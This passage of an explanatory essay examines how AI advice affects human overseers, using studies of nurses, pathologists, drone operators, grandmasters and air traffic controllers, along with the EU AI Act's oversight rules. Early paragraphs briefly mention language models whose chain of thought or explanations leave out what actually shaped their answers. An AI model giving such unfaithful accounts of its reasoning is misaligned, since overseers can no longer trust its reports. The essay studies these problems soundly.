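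Extreme persuasion also made people slower. The researchers started timing only once the whole explanation was on the screen, so the measured delay excludes the time people spent watching the text appear. An operator short of time would have lost seconds without making a better decision. But the participants were not experts, they had no deadline, and the explanations gave reasons to accept the model's prediction without indicating when to doubt it. An explanation that gave a trained operator something to check might do better.

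### Understanding how the model works

Perhaps people would judge a model's output better if they understood how the model works in general, not just why it gave a particular answer. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 people who had little experience of AI writing assistants. Each wrote a job application letter under time pressure with an assistant's help. Beforehand, half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched one that also explained how it works. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the assistant's suggestions.

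The people who had learned how the assistant works understood it better and found it easier to use. But they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions, and their letters contained more grammatical errors. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made these participants trust it too much. The study is small, and its pilot with eight people found the opposite. In the pilot, 11% of the suggestions accepted by those who knew how the assistant worked contained errors, compared with 22% for the others. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone removes explanations from a training course.

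It does fit the distinction between knowing how a machine works and knowing when it will be wrong. For programmed automation, the two often go together. The same paper cites earlier research in which drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control were better at overriding it when it behaved unsafely than drivers who knew only how to work the controls. That logic includes the conditions under which it brakes. A general account of how a language model predicts the next word includes no such conditions, so a writer can't use it to tell which of the next ten suggestions has a mistake, and the participants still had to read every one.

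### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

People can sometimes understand unfamiliar reasoning. AlphaZero, a chess program from the AI company DeepMind, learned by playing against itself without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find ideas inside AlphaZero that human players did not have and teach them to four leading grandmasters.

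Researchers first searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished its chosen line of play from worse alternatives. Because many of these patterns could be meaningless or already familiar, they kept those that were uncommon in human games, then trained a weaker version of the program on positions that illustrated each one. If the weaker program then chose better moves in new positions involving the same idea, they treated the idea as teachable.

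Each grandmaster first looked for the best move in a set of positions without help. The player then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuation for each position, and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas. Nobody described the ideas in words, so the players had to infer them from the examples.

All four players did better on the final set than on the first, with gains of 6 to 42 percentage points. Each set had only 12 or 16 positions, so the smallest gain was one more correct answer and the largest was five. The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so ordinary practice or slightly easier positions may explain some of the improvement.

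The study gave each player no more than 16 worked examples, but it relied on how much they already knew. They were among the best chess players in the world and had spent most of their lives on the game. The researchers had also selected ideas that were likely to be teachable and found clear examples of each. Most operators supervise machines in settings where nobody can calculate the best action as exactly as in chess, and where no researcher has prepared examples. Still, the result shows that an expert can learn part of a model's approach from well-chosen cases. Operators would have to do this learning in training, long before they have a minute to accept or reject the machine's advice.

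### People misreport their reasons too

It may be unfair to demand faithful explanations from machines when people do not give them either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often have little insight into what causes their own behaviour. In one of their studies, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but no one mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

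They also discussed a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier that closely resembles the planted hints. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for someone holding one to reach the other. When they were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one of the cords swinging. Most of them soon thought of tying a weight to one cord and swinging it within reach. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said Maier's hint had helped.

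Nisbett and Wilson thought that people asked for their reasons often give a plausible theory of why someone would act that way. Anthropic describes the model in the addition study similarly, as giving the standard explanation because it has learned what such explanations look like. But Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people who think aloud during a task are more reliable than people who explain themselves afterwards. A chain of thought is more like thinking aloud, which is one reason to expect it to be more reliable than a later explanation, but the hint experiments show that it can still leave out what influenced the answer.

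If surgeons, pilots and soldiers can work together without accurate knowledge of their own minds, an operator may not need a faithful explanation from a machine. This is a good objection to the idea that transparency is always necessary. But people do not cooperate mainly by examining each other's accounts of their reasoning. They have similar senses and limits, have often had the same training, and know from experience which tasks are hard and how tiredness or haste affects judgement. A captain can guess that a first officer busy with a checklist will miss a radio call, even if neither could explain how attention works.

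A human colleague can be just as opaque as a model and still be easier to predict. Vafa and his co-authors found some support for this. Their participants were fairly good at predicting whether a person who had answered one question correctly would get a related one right, but much worse at predicting this for a language model. Because a model writes like a person, operators may apply expectations to it that only work for people.

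People do not always predict each other well either, as when Gettysburg's watch team fired on its own strike group's jets. Operators can also learn something about when to doubt a model if they regularly see its failures and quickly find out that they were failures. In the study by Marusich and colleagues, participants received feedback after every case, and those who saw only the model's prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. These lessons may stop being true when the developer replaces the model, because the new version can fail on different cases while its answers read much the same.

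## Nurses using an AI early-warning tool

A hospital early-warning tool uses a patient's vital signs and test results to estimate how likely that patient is to need emergency care soon. A nurse watching many patients can use the estimate to decide whom to see first. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested how such a tool affects its user's judgement in a study published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. Woods had raised much the same question about doctors and expert systems in the 1980s.

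### Ten patients, four displays

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study of 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, and 12 licensed nurses. In a simulation of remote patient monitoring, each participant assessed ten historical intensive care cases. They saw the patient's demographics, vital signs and lab results for every case. For some cases, the display also included the AI's prediction (a percentage, shown with a solid red bar), annotations highlighting the data relevant to the patient's condition, or both.

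Participants then rated how concerned they were about the patient. The university gives the scale as 0 to 10, while the researchers' own essay, AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), gives it as 1 to 10. The discrepancy matters little here, because the results concern differences between ratings. Participants did well if they rated emergency patients high and the others low. In simplified form, leaving out the adjustment for clinical experience, the measure is

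**separation = average concern for emergency patients − average concern for other patients**

**change in judgement = (separation with AI − separation without AI) ÷ separation without AI**

Participants' judgement was 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when the AI's predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

### How judgement can fall by more than 100%

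A fall of 100% means the separation is zero, so participants worry equally about the emergencies and the stable patients. A larger fall means they worry more about the stable patients.

This can happen even if nobody trusts the machine blindly. Suppose a nurse without AI gives emergency patients an average rating of 7 and stable patients an average of 4. The tool is always certain, so its prediction amounts to a 10 or a 0. The nurse is sceptical and gives it a quarter of the weight, leaving three quarters for her own judgement:

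| Prediction | Concern for emergencies | Concern for stable patients | Separation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 | – |
| Correct | 7.75 | 3.00 | 4.75 | +58% |
| Wrong | 5.25 | 5.50 | −0.25 | −108% |

These numbers are invented, and other mixtures of trust and certainty would give similar results, but they may help explain why the harm in the experiment was larger than the benefit. A correct prediction adds less because it mostly repeats what a competent nurse already thinks, while a wrong one worsens her judgment on cases she would have judged well alone. The nurse in the example has changed no rating by more than 1.75 points, but if she has time for only one patient, she will probably choose the wrong patient.

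### The red bar and the annotations

Adding annotations to the prediction did not significantly change the results. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, helping in some cases and misleading in others. Participants followed wrong predictions even when the data on the same screen did not support them. Rayo said that whatever the annotations contributed was "roundly overwhelmed by the presence of that indicator", the red bar.

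Participants needed some sign that a particular prediction was wrong, and neither the percentage nor the highlighted data reliably gave them one. This problem differs from the unfaithful explanations that language models can give, because the annotations pointed to real measurements that participants could read for themselves. Even a faithful account of the algorithm would not have supplied a missing fact about the patient.

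Neither the nurses nor the algorithm was better in every case, so someone who knew which to believe each time could have outperformed both. The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily without it. But when it gave misleading predictions for those cases, nurses consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

Morey, Rayo and Woods write in AI Frontiers that their follow-on analyses suggest the nurses did not reliably recognise when predictions were right or wrong, and that the AI changed how they thought about the patients. They do not blame laziness. Their explanation may be right, but ratings alone can hardly establish it. A nurse who reads the chart differently because of the red bar would give the same ratings as one who reads it correctly and then moves her rating towards the bar.

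Participants' limited clinical experience may have made them more willing to defer to the AI, but it cannot by itself explain the fall, because they separated the same kinds of patients better without AI. Missing data cannot explain it either, because participants had the chart in every condition. Haste is unlikely to be the main cause, because neither the university nor the essay mentions a deadline. An experiment with pathologists, described in the next section, varied the time limit directly.

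### Joint Activity Testing

The study used Joint Activity Testing, a method the Ohio State laboratory has developed since 2020. Testers choose cases that get harder in ways that matter for the job, including some the AI handles well, some it handles moderately well and some it handles badly. People work through the cases with and without the AI. The testers then plot the joint performance of people and AI against case difficulty to see where and how steeply it falls. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* uses the word "brittleness" for performance that collapses in critical scenarios. In the nurse study, much of the difficulty came from the AI, since results were worst where its predictions were most misleading.

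An average over all cases would conceal this. Suppose the tool in the example above is right about 90% of patients and wrong about the other 10%. The average change in judgement is

**0.90 × 58% − 0.10 × 108% ≈ +41%**

A hospital that saw only this average would reasonably buy the tool, although the tool reverses the nurse's priorities for one patient in ten. The average would stay positive until about 35% of the predictions were wrong. It also lets a gain where the nurse was already right offset a loss where a patient is deteriorating unnoticed, even though the gain does nothing for that patient.

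Testing the algorithm alone would conceal the problem too. It would show 90% accuracy and leave the hospital to assume that nurses catch the other 10%. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader complaint of this kind about AI research, objecting that the dominant way of evaluating AI concentrates on what it can do by itself.

Morey, Rayo and Woods draw three rules from their work. Developers should test AI together with the people who will use it; they should report strong, mediocre and poor AI performance separately; and they should not rely on patching each failure a test reveals, because a patch can introduce new faults and no test covers every situation. They would rather designers helped people recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted. One of their preliminary design principles is that a machine should show people how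 it is mismatched with the world, even when it cannot detect the mismatch itself. This standard is demanding, but a chart that makes a steady rise in heart rate obvious might meet part of it, because the nurse could see the trend whatever the algorithm predicted.

The method's inventors acknowledge that it is slow and expensive compared with an automated test of an algorithm, and they are writing software and a simplified guide to make it easier to use. They report that every technology they have tested this way looked impressive in isolation but turned out to have significant vulnerabilities. Since they choose difficult cases on purpose, it is not very surprising that they find vulnerabilities, and this finding does not show a buyer whether the vulnerabilities are common enough to outweigh the benefits.

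### How far the nurse study reaches

The same reservation applies to the 120% figure, which describes the cases in which the AI was most misleading. The researchers selected cases to cover a range of AI performance and did not measure how often nurses in a hospital would meet one this misleading. If it happened with one patient in a thousand, the tool might still save lives overall, and the question would be whether nurses could recover when the AI misled them.

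The number of cases is a more serious limit than the number of participants. With 462 people, the researchers could estimate fairly precisely how people respond to each of the ten patients in the set, but another thousand students would not show how anyone would respond to an eleventh. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describe the method as a way to extrapolate to untested situations by following the trend as the challenge increases, but ten cases provide little data for estimating that trend.

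Twelve licensed nurses are also too few to settle whether experienced staff would be less swayed by the red bar. The researchers adjusted for clinical experience, and they say other studies have found that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who recovers from its mistakes. Unlike the participants, working nurses can walk to the bedside, repeat a measurement or ask a colleague. They also work among constant alarms and interruptions, which might make them more inclined to rely on a single red bar. The simulation does not show which influence is stronger.

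### When a pair beats its better member

The wider literature offers some help with the question of how often people and AI do well together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers converted every result to the same unit, Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

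***g* = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation**

The human-AI pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better partner alone in each experiment (*g* = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). The first figure may be somewhat inflated, because tests suggested that journals favour studies in which AI helps people. The tests found no sign of publication bias in the second figure.

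The result depended strongly on who was better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the pair usually beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the pair fell short of the AI (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for different tasks. Participants saw an AI prediction, and in some cases a description of how accurate the AI was on that type of example:

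| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people choose between their own answer and the AI's without any idea which is right, their joint accuracy must lie between the two separate scores. Following the AI in a random 78% of cases would give the 69% for hotel reviews, since 0.78 × 73 + 0.22 × 55 ≈ 69. No random mixture could give the 90% for birds, so those participants must have known something about when to believe the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better at judging advice about it, but the experiments did not measure that ability separately.

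The nurses might have achieved a result like the one for birds if they had had a way to choose between the tool's judgment and their own. In the hotel task, people probably lost accuracy mainly by rejecting good advice from a stronger partner, whereas the nurses did worse because they accepted bad advice on cases they would have handled well. More trust would have helped the hotel group and hurt the nurses, so neither "trust the machine" nor "stay sceptical" is good general advice.

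In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The designers of only three experiments divided the task into parts and assigned each part in advance to the person or the AI. On average, those pairs did slightly better than the better partner alone, but with only four results, the difference could easily have been chance. Across all the experiments, explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well the pairs did, which agrees with what Morey and his colleagues found about annotations.

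A larger update covers generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies, and by October 2026 the agents had extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, pairs beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than the better of the two partners working alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Dividing the work was associated with better results on both measures. Unlike in 2024, explanations were also associated with a larger improvement over people alone. The researchers treat both associations as exploratory, because experiments that include explanations may differ in other ways. They also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. It is safest to conclude that the value of explanations varies with the task and the design.

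### A success in breast screening

A large Swedish trial shows that people and AI can work well together in medicine. Gommers and colleagues published its full results in The Lancet in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though this difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had also shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

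The results for the nurses and the Swedish trial differ partly because the researchers measured different things. The Swedish trial measured whether screening improved overall in an unselected group of women, while Morey and his colleagues chose the cases in which AI helps or harms most. Both findings could be true of the same tool. The AI may have misled radiologists on some of the 106,000 women's mammograms, and an overall detection rate would not reveal those cases. Researchers could look for them with a joint activity test of the screening system, and a large trial of the nurses' tool could show whether its benefits outweigh its failures.

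The work in Sweden was also organised differently. The AI sorted the mammograms by risk, and one radiologist read most of them while two read those with the highest scores. This gave the AI its own task of deciding where a second reader would be most useful, which is closer to the divided labour in the meta-analyses than to a red bar beside a chart. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images, and a mark gives an expert something specific to check, whereas a bare percentage does not. But the annotations shown to the nurses also pointed to specific data, and they still misled the nurses when they were wrong, so having something to check is not enough. Radiologists may check the marks effectively because they are trained to read images.

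The two studies differ in their users, tasks and selection of cases, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed to their results. The Swedish study compared radiologists using AI with radiologists alone. It shows that AI improved the service, but not whether radiologists with AI did better than AI alone.

### What the law asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act, a law passed in 2024, makes human oversight a condition for selling AI systems that it classes as high-risk. In the consolidated text, published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be in a position to

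- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and notice anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene or stop the system safely.

The provider builds some of these measures into the product and specifies others for the organisation that uses it. All of them apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a tool that only advises may need less than one that acts.

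Morey, Rayo and Woods complain that Article 14, like the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, calls for human oversight without examining how AI affects people's decisions. Their experiment provides some support for this complaint. Participants could disregard any prediction, and in some conditions they had annotations to help them interpret the case, but they still did worse with a misleading prediction than with no AI. Knowing a system's general limitations would not have shown them which of ten predictions to reject. Awareness of automation bias might have helped, but none of the four conditions included a warning about it.

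The article does, however, require that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could reasonably ask a manufacturer to prove this in tests with nurses. But it does not prescribe a test or a pass mark. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias, and that a duty to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce. A provider can explain the bias in a manual, but the hospital decides how many patients each nurse watches.

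Technical standards could fill some of the gap, because the law presumes that a system built to an approved standard complies. Most of these standards do not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, cites the delay in preparing standards as one reason for changing the rules.

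The AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, now apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. They cover AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an independent body must assess the device before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this includes the vast majority of AI medical devices, including most software that supports clinical decisions. An early-warning tool for nurses would probably be covered. Manufacturers had lobbied to meet the AI requirements through medical device law alone but did not succeed, and the industry body MedTech Europe expressed its disappointment in *AI Act deal lands* (2026).

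They may still get much of what they wanted. The amended law lets the European Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has also proposed a reform that would put device law first and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. The European Parliament planned to vote on that reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). If it becomes law, medical device rules may decide whether anyone has to test a tool like this one together with nurses.

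## Pathologists advised by AI under time limits

The nursing students who followed a misleading red bar apparently had no deadline, so people can accept bad advice without being rushed. A deadline might make matters worse, because checking a machine's answer takes time and someone running short may skip the check. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 people who work in pathology, the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from tissue samples.

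### Twenty images, seen twice

The participants estimated tumour cell percentage, the share of cells in a sample that are cancerous. Some genetic tests work only if the sample contains enough tumour DNA. If a pathologist overestimates the share, the laboratory may run a test that misses a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting the cells would be more accurate but takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate by eye. Their estimates often differ, partly because they must judge the number of cells rather than the area the cells cover, and cells vary greatly in size.

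The participants were 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one staff member without a medical degree. More than half had over 15 years' experience. Each first estimated 20 images alone. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again, this time with an AI's percentage, marks on the cells it had detected, and example images meant to explain its reasoning. In each round, ten images had a ten-second countdown and ten had no time limit.

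The AI was a working system, not a simulation. The researchers had trained it on one collection of breast cancer images and took the test images from three collections. It was highly accurate on about half of the test images and made substantial errors on the rest.

### Measuring the pull of advice

Psychologists measure how far advice moves an estimate with a ratio called the weight of advice:

**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)**

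Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI's figure is 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight given to the advice is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20) = 0.5, because the estimate moved halfway to the AI's figure. A weight of 0 means the advice didn't change the estimate, and 1 means the pathologist adopted the AI's figure completely.

The ratio becomes awkward when people move past the advice or away from it, because it then leaves the range from 0 to 1. It is also undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it can explode when the two are close. If the first estimate is 39%, the advice 40% and the final estimate 30%, the weight is −9, and a few such values can swamp an average. Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a normalised version that always lies between 0 and 1:

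**normalised reliance = distance moved ÷ (distance moved + distance from the final estimate to the advice)**

With a first estimate of 20% and advice of 40%, the two measures compare as follows:

| Final estimate | Weight of advice | Normalised reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 1 | 1 |
| 45% | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 15% | −0.25 | 0.17 |

The drawback appears in the last row, where a pathologist who moved away from the advice gets a positive score, as if the advice had been mildly persuasive.

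### What the countdown changed

Pathologists relied on the AI more under the countdown, with mean normalised reliance rising from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). The AI also made their estimates more accurate. Without a time limit, their average error was 13.55 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.74 with AI. Under the countdown, it was 15.29 alone and 12.23 with AI.

To count cases of automation bias, the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one method of DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, participants who had been right alone switched to the wrong side after wrong advice. In another 29, participants who had been wrong alone switched to the correct side after correct advice. By this measure, switching towards the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though the average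 error fell. Wrong advice must have misled participants in more than 7% of the cases where they received it, because the 560 estimates include those for which the AI was right.

Half of the 38 cases occurred under the countdown and half without it, but the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

With only 28 participants, the study supports some of these findings better than others. The evidence is strongest for the rise in reliance, because the researchers compared each person with themselves. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.11 for that rise. The equal counts of 19 are much weaker evidence that time pressure makes no difference, since with 280 estimates in each condition the true difference could be up to about four percentage points in either direction. The larger errors under the countdown could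 easily be due to chance. There were only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely, so the interval for the difference runs from roughly −4 to 21 points. The participants also came from one professional network and judged only 20 images, without the patients' clinical details. In a real laboratory, time pressure comes from a backlog of samples rather than a countdown for each one.

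The two estimates were two weeks apart, and no comparison group repeated the task without AI. A larger sample would not fix this. People rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, and the normalised measure counts any change as reliance. If estimates vary more under a countdown, the measure could rise even if the AI had no more influence.

Pathologists with more professional experience relied less on the AI. Reliance was 0.06 lower for each step on a four-step scale from under five years to over 15. It was also lower among pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point scale, though this result was of borderline statistical significance. Higher confidence while using the AI went with higher reliance, perhaps because people feel surer when a machine's estimate matches their own.

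Lower reliance is not always better, since an experienced pathologist may also discard good advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured how well people tell good AI advice from bad. Twenty of them used novices, so even a small study of experts is useful.

### Is it a mistake to lean harder?

A pathologist who has only ten seconds makes worse estimates alone, while the AI is as accurate as before. Giving its advice more weight may then be sensible. If two estimates have independent errors and neither tends to be too high or too low, the best way to combine them is

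**best weight for the advice = own error² ÷ (own error² + AI's error²)**

The participants' own error was 13.55 points without the countdown and 15.29 with it. If the AI's error were 14 points, the best weight to give its advice would be 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. These weights match the observed reliance exactly, but only by coincidence, because the 14 is invented. For any AI error between 10 and 20 points, the best weight rises by about 0.05 or 0.06 with the countdown, so the observed rise is close to what a sensible person would choose.

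That reasoning applies to the average case, and the formula does not help identify wrong advice. The pathologists had some ability to spot it. When the AI was closer to the truth than their first estimate, its figure had a weight of 0.74 in a statistical model of their final estimates, compared with 0.30 when it was further away. Part of this gap may be a statistical artifact, because an unusually bad first estimate tends to be followed by a better one whatever the advice. Even if the whole gap is real, a weight of 0.30 means they could not disregard poor advice altogether.

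### Experiments that disagree

Earlier studies conflict on whether people rely more on automation when time is short. Rosbach and colleagues cite *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (Rice, Hughes and colleagues, 2008) as finding that they do, and Rieger and Manzey (2022) as finding the opposite.

An experiment on airport security gives some idea why. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had 45 novices search X-ray images of bags for guns and knives, with either five or ten seconds per bag. For half the bags, an automated aid first indicated whether there was a threat. The shorter limit reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, but the researchers found no sign that it made people rely more on the aid. The aid was right only 85% of the time, and people did slightly better without it (88.3%) than with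 it (86.3%), so they had little reason to rely on it. The researchers add that earlier experiments by Rice's group used much stronger time pressure, which may have left people no choice but to rely on the aid.

The balance was different in a test of face matching. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both showed the same person. Participants then saw a simulated recognition system's answer and could change their own. The researchers had truthfully told them that the system was right 92.3% of the time. People switched between "same" and "different" in 17.7% of trials after a two-second look and 14.8% after ten seconds.

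Some of that increase occurred because people's first answers were worse after a short look, so they disagreed with an accurate system more often and had more occasions to switch. Hua and colleagues found no significant rise in the acceptance of wrong verdicts, but the system made only two errors at each time limit, too few to rule one out. Even with the system's help, people were right less than 80% of the time, and they would have done better by accepting every verdict.

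Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, looked at speed as well as accuracy. In the larger of their two experiments, 316 people solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. Some worked without a clock, while others saw timers that recommended a minute per puzzle. The AI's suggestion was the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and wrong otherwise. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of second-best and wrong suggestions that people adopted:

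| | Overreliance, no timer → timer | Seconds per puzzle | Score out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 |
| AI's suggestion first | 41% → 59% | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 |
| Own answer first, then the suggestion | 36% → 44% | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 |

When the suggestion came first, hurried people accepted many more flawed suggestions, yet their score hardly fell. This was partly because a second-best medicine still earned half marks, and partly because they would have done so badly without the AI. The AI raised the score by 0.11 when people had plenty of time and by 0.23 when they did not.

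The smaller experiment, in which 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks, found no significant rise in overreliance when the suggestion came first. People who had worked under a time limit kept their hurried habits after it was removed. Rosbach's pathologists also did both timed and untimed trials in each round. If they carried habits over in the same way, Rosbach's study would understate the effect of the countdown.

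### How long a check takes

The AI's accuracy relative to its users' explains much of the disagreement. People relied more on the face-matching system, which was far more accurate than they were, and on the puzzle AI, which scored 0.70 while they scored 0.51 working alone under time pressure. They did not rely more on the luggage aid, which was no more accurate than they were.

How long a check takes probably matters too. A time limit can prevent a check only if people would otherwise have made it. Without a timer or any AI, people spent 86 seconds on an alien puzzle, so a one-minute target cut their reasoning short. In the luggage task, people with ten seconds took 4.8 seconds on average to give a correct answer, so a five-second limit still left enough time for many searches. Checking a tumour estimate thoroughly would mean counting cells, which is impractical in routine work even without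 a countdown. Without the time limit, the pathologists could look for longer but still had no realistic way to verify the AI's figure, which may be why the countdown made so little difference.

The effect of a deadline also depends on which part of the decision it shortens. The face-matching test limited how long people could look at the evidence but not how long they could take to respond to the advice. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and others that tested the two limits separately. Less time to look before answering did not consistently increase reliance on the advice. Less time to revise an answer after seeing the advice usually reduced reliance, since people with no time to reconsider tend to keep the answer they already have.

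### Two and a half seconds over a drone's target

Two experiments with simulated drones put people under much tighter time limits. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), 17 people in virtual reality watched the ground from a moving drone and had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object was a target. A marker around the object showed how the AI had classified it, red for a target and blue for anything else. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong.

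When the marker was the wrong colour and the light was poor, people were right only 43.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The researchers then simulated teams by combining the answers of people who had worked separately. In poor light, a majority vote of eight people was right 99.0% of the time when the AI was right, but 42.6% of the time when it was wrong. Voting cancels out independent mistakes, but here the same false cue had misled most people.

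Participants who followed a wrong cue may have seen the object correctly and deferred to the cue anyway. Brain recordings suggested that their visual responses still differed between targets and other objects. With so few participants, this finding is tentative. If it holds, some errors come from how people weigh the cue against what they have seen, and more viewing time alone would not prevent them.

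The researchers varied the light and kept the deadline the same, so the experiment does not show that time pressure caused the errors. Their second study, *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), varied when the advice arrived. One AI gave its cue instantly, and the other was slower but more accurate. When the cue was misleading, individuals were right 50.2% of the time with the fast AI and 61.1% with the slow one. Simulated teams of eight were right 74.1% and 100% of the time, respectively.

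Speed and accuracy changed together, so either could explain why the fast AI did more harm. But accuracy is an unlikely cause, because people who notice that an AI is less accurate should follow it less. The researchers think the delay gave operators time to form their own view.

### Answering before the machine does

If so, designers could protect people from bad advice by showing it only after they have answered. Swaroop and colleagues studied this by varying when participants under time pressure saw the AI's suggestion. For the half most prone to overreliance, accuracy on hard puzzles was 55% when the suggestion came first and 70% when they had to answer first. The other half did about equally well either way.

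Across all these participants, the extra step of answering first raised the time per puzzle from 43 seconds to 66, which means about nine puzzles in ten minutes instead of fourteen. A pathologist who can estimate a tumour percentage in ten seconds would probably have time to do so before seeing the AI's figure, but a drone operator with 2.5 seconds would hardly have time to answer twice.

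## Air traffic controllers judging AI agents

A drone operator with 2.5 seconds to identify a target has no time to study how an AI reached its answer. An air traffic controller often has several minutes before two aircraft come too close, which is long enough to read an AI's plan if a display can show it clearly. Designers can still build such displays before they give an AI any control. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that controllers' current tools predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts but do not suggest how to resolve them.

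### The controller's task

A controller is responsible for a block of airspace called a sector and must hand each aircraft to the next sector at an agreed place and height. Until then, the controller issues clearances, which are instructions to change heading or height. At cruising heights, any two aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

Controllers must do more than keep aircraft these distances apart. NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic control, teaches its trainees to "ensure" separation by giving clearances that would keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction followed. Suppose one aircraft has to climb through the path of another. Clearing it all the way up and planning to turn it two minutes later does not ensure separation, because the radio may fail or the pilot may respond slowly. The controller can make the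 crossing safe by first clearing it to a height 1,000 feet below the other aircraft.

An air traffic controller who shared the job with an AI agent would need to know which aircraft the agent had taken into account, what it would do next, and in what conditions its plans became unreliable. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study of an imagined live trial, points out that an instructor can ask a trainee "why did you do that?" and get an answer in a controller's own terms. The controller would want to know why an agent had chosen a particular aircraft, moment and size of turn.

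### Hawk and Falcon

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has built a digital twin of UK airspace, a detailed virtual copy based on real flight data. It has developed several AI agents, including Hawk and Falcon, to control the simulated traffic.

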